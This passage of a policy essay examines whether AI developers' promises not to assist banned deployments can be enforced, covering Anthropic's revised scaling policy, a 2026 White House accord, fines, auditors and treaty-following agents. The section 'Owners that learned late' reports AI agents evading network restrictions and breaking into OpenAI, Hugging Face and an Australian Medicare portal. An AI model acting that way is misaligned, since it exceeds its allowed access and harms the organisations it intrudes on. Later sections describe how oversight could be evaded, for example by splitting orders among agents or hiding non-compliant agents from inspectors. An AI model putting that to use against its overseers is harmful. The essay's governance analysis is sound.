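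Zhu used Anthropic's language models for most of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. That pattern is still worrying for a non-assistance pledge, because if each developer wrote the promise into its own framework, any of them could narrow the definition of assistance in a routine update, and the other signatories might not notice. A common text that no company can edit alone would prevent this.

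#### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known change was Anthropic's. Its first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company publicly dropped this pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

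Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. The announcement cites a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also said the old policy had some success because it pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests at a reasonable cost.

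An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy included a warning that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it also implies that the pledge was never binding. Anthropic rewrote it before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep.

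Under Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
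- **Its competitors are safe.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A promise that depends on competitors' behaviour therefore needs someone to monitor that behaviour. Without a verification body, a company can sincerely conclude that the condition has not been met and carry on.

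A promise not to assist should be easier to keep than a promise to pause. A company that pauses may fall behind permanently, whereas one that refuses a customer loses only a sale. The customer may then go to a competitor, which makes the refusal less useful, but the company that refused can still build its next model. Anthropic's reversal is therefore stronger evidence against promises to pause than against promises not to assist.

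#### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
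2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

These commitments apply to models that the company itself trains or deploys, not to help it gives others. They therefore suit Nvidia poorly, since its most likely contribution to an unsanctioned deployment would be chips. A signatory could meet all four while supplying a banned system abroad.

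The accord is voluntary and does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on what the auditor examines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Legislators could then add a duty to check customers and a ban on assistance, neither of which is among the four layers.

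### What could make a promise costly to break

The accord and the frameworks rely mainly on reputation. Several other mechanisms could add a penalty or make a breach easier to discover, but a developer can withdraw from most of them.

| Device | Status in late 2026 | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a penalty | A proposal | The parties together, or each when it expires |
| Customer checks | Partly company policy, partly law | The company, or the government that made the rule |
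| Outside auditors | In some companies' policies and in the accord | The company, unless a law requires them |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | The company |
| Fines for breaking its own framework | Law in California | The legislature, though the company can rewrite the framework |

#### Fines and contracts

California requires large AI developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. When a company makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised in its framework not to help banned deployments could therefore remove the promise and publish a justification, rather than risk a fine for breaking it.

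The fine is also small. Suppose that a suspicious customer brings a developer $3 million a year in profit, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering what the customer is doing. A $1 million fine then costs the developer $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh a year's profit.

Developers could agree to a penalty of that size in a contract. Each would deposit money with a neutral bank, and an arbitrator would decide whether a company had broken the promise. The contract should also require companies to give notice before leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, whereas Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, which could mean no notice at all. Competition law may limit agreements among rivals to refuse the same customers, so governments would probably have to approve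 the contract first.

Companies have good reasons to resist putting up a deposit. An honest developer could lose the money because a customer deceived it, unless the contract excused developers that had carried out the agreed checks.

#### Knowing the customer

Developers already make some checks. Anthropic's policy, for example, mentions access controls for trusted users who are exempt from certain filters, which requires the company to know something about who they are. The November 2026 American rule on remote access also gives chip suppliers a strong reason to demand information about a data centre's customers.

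An identity check works best against a person using a false name. The trading company in the invented case has genuine registration papers and a real person as its director, so it would pass unless somebody also asked who owns and funds it. The developer would have to repeat those questions, since a government could buy a respectable company after it has passed.

Companies can relax their own checks whenever a large customer complains. A legal duty is harder to relax, and it protects careful firms from losing business to careless ones, but only within the countries that impose it.

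#### Auditors and evaluators

Some companies had promised outside audits before the accord. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, committed to having an outside party check each year that it was following its framework. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An auditor doing such a review could confirm that a company had filled in a form about each customer without checking whether the customer was a front.

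Auditors also need the freedom to publish. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to let outside evaluators report without interference. But Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets external reviewers of its risk reports publish their concerns, subject to confidentiality, and bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. A trust separate from the board must approve the choice of reviewers. The board can still change these rules after consulting the trust.

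Embedded evaluators would have closer access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can inspect a system and warn about it without having the power to stop it. The paper proposes that companies first publish who has that power, then sign contracts that give it to an outsider, and finally accept a law that makes the arrangement permanent.

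Such evaluators could miss covert support if they don't check the right records. An expert in dangerous model behaviour might never open the sales records, and those records might identify only a trading company. A non-assistance pledge would need at least one evaluator with experience of financial investigations and access to contracts, payments and large transfers of data. That evaluator could also receive reports from whistleblowers who don't trust their managers.

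Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a test for any claim of control. A company should name the person responsible, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can check, and a way to stop the activity that it has used or tested. For a non-assistance pledge, the company could name the person who can cut off a customer and publish how many customers it has refused. It could then let an evaluator pose as a front company and measure how long the account takes to be closed. Few companies would want to publish the result, but it would be better evidence of control than another policy document.

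### Owners that learned late

All these devices assume that a developer can detect what is happening on its own systems, but recent incidents show that this can be slow. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

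In another incident, an OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

Anthropic found similar cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. It scanned about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the evidence, but nobody had recognised it.

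These delays concern accidents. Nobody at OpenAI ordered an agent to enter a government portal, so the company had no advance plan to conceal the intrusion. Covert support is deliberate, so the supporter knows about it from the first day and tries to hide it. We therefore can't use 84 days as an estimate of how long covert support would stay hidden.

Covert support could take longer to discover because somebody is hiding it. It could also be discovered sooner, because investigators are used to looking for regular payments and large contracts, whereas an agent may do something nobody expected.

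The incidents do support the narrower conclusion that a developer deceived by others may honestly not know that a customer is running a banned system, even if its own logs contain the evidence. To keep a ban on *knowing* assistance from excusing such ignorance for months, members could require developers to search their records at fixed intervals and to report a suspected breach within, say, 72 hours of finding it. A reporting deadline alone would not have helped much in the Medicare case, because more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew.

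### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could build the pledge into the AI systems that carry out their orders, rather than watch people more closely. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes agents that generally obey instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. States would first agree on the treaty's text. Each agent would then interpret its orders, compare them with the treaty, and carry out only those that complied.

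Suppose a finance ministry uses such an agent to make payments, and the treaty forbids assistance to unapproved deployments. An official orders the agent to pay the rent for the engineers' data centre. If the agent identifies the payment's purpose, it refuses, even if a minister has approved the payment. A government could bind itself this way against a later change of mind, without having to wait for a court or an inspector to discover the breach.

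The article says this could be a "verifiable and self-executing" commitment if it proves technically and legally feasible. It also recommends that the law treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them. That would remove one excuse for covert support, since a government could not blame its software for a forbidden payment. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later.

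Whether an agent refuses also depends on what information the agent has. The official could divide the task into orders that each look lawful on their own, asking one agent to lend money to a trading company and another to book computing time for a translation service. An agent that refused every unexplained payment would be safer but useless to an intelligence service, which makes many secret payments for reasons the treaty allows.

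The main objection is that outsiders must verify that the government is using the agents it promised. A government could show foreign inspectors an obedient agent and use a different one the next day. Even if inspectors could check an agent's weights, they would need access to the computers of a finance ministry or an intelligence service, and states usually refuse that kind of access.

Random checks are an unreliable way to catch violations. If a government runs 10,000 agents, ten of which ignore the treaty, inspectors who test 100 at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. If the government leaves those ten off the list it gives inspectors, the chance is zero. The government could also have an officer make the payment by hand, without using AI.

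Treaty-following agents are therefore more promising for a government that intends to comply but cannot fully control its own officials. If an intelligence officer tried to fund a banned deployment without permission, the ministry's payment system would block the payment, which could alert his superiors. If his superiors want to provide the support themselves, they can choose a system that allows it, and other governments would again have to detect the support by tracing the money.
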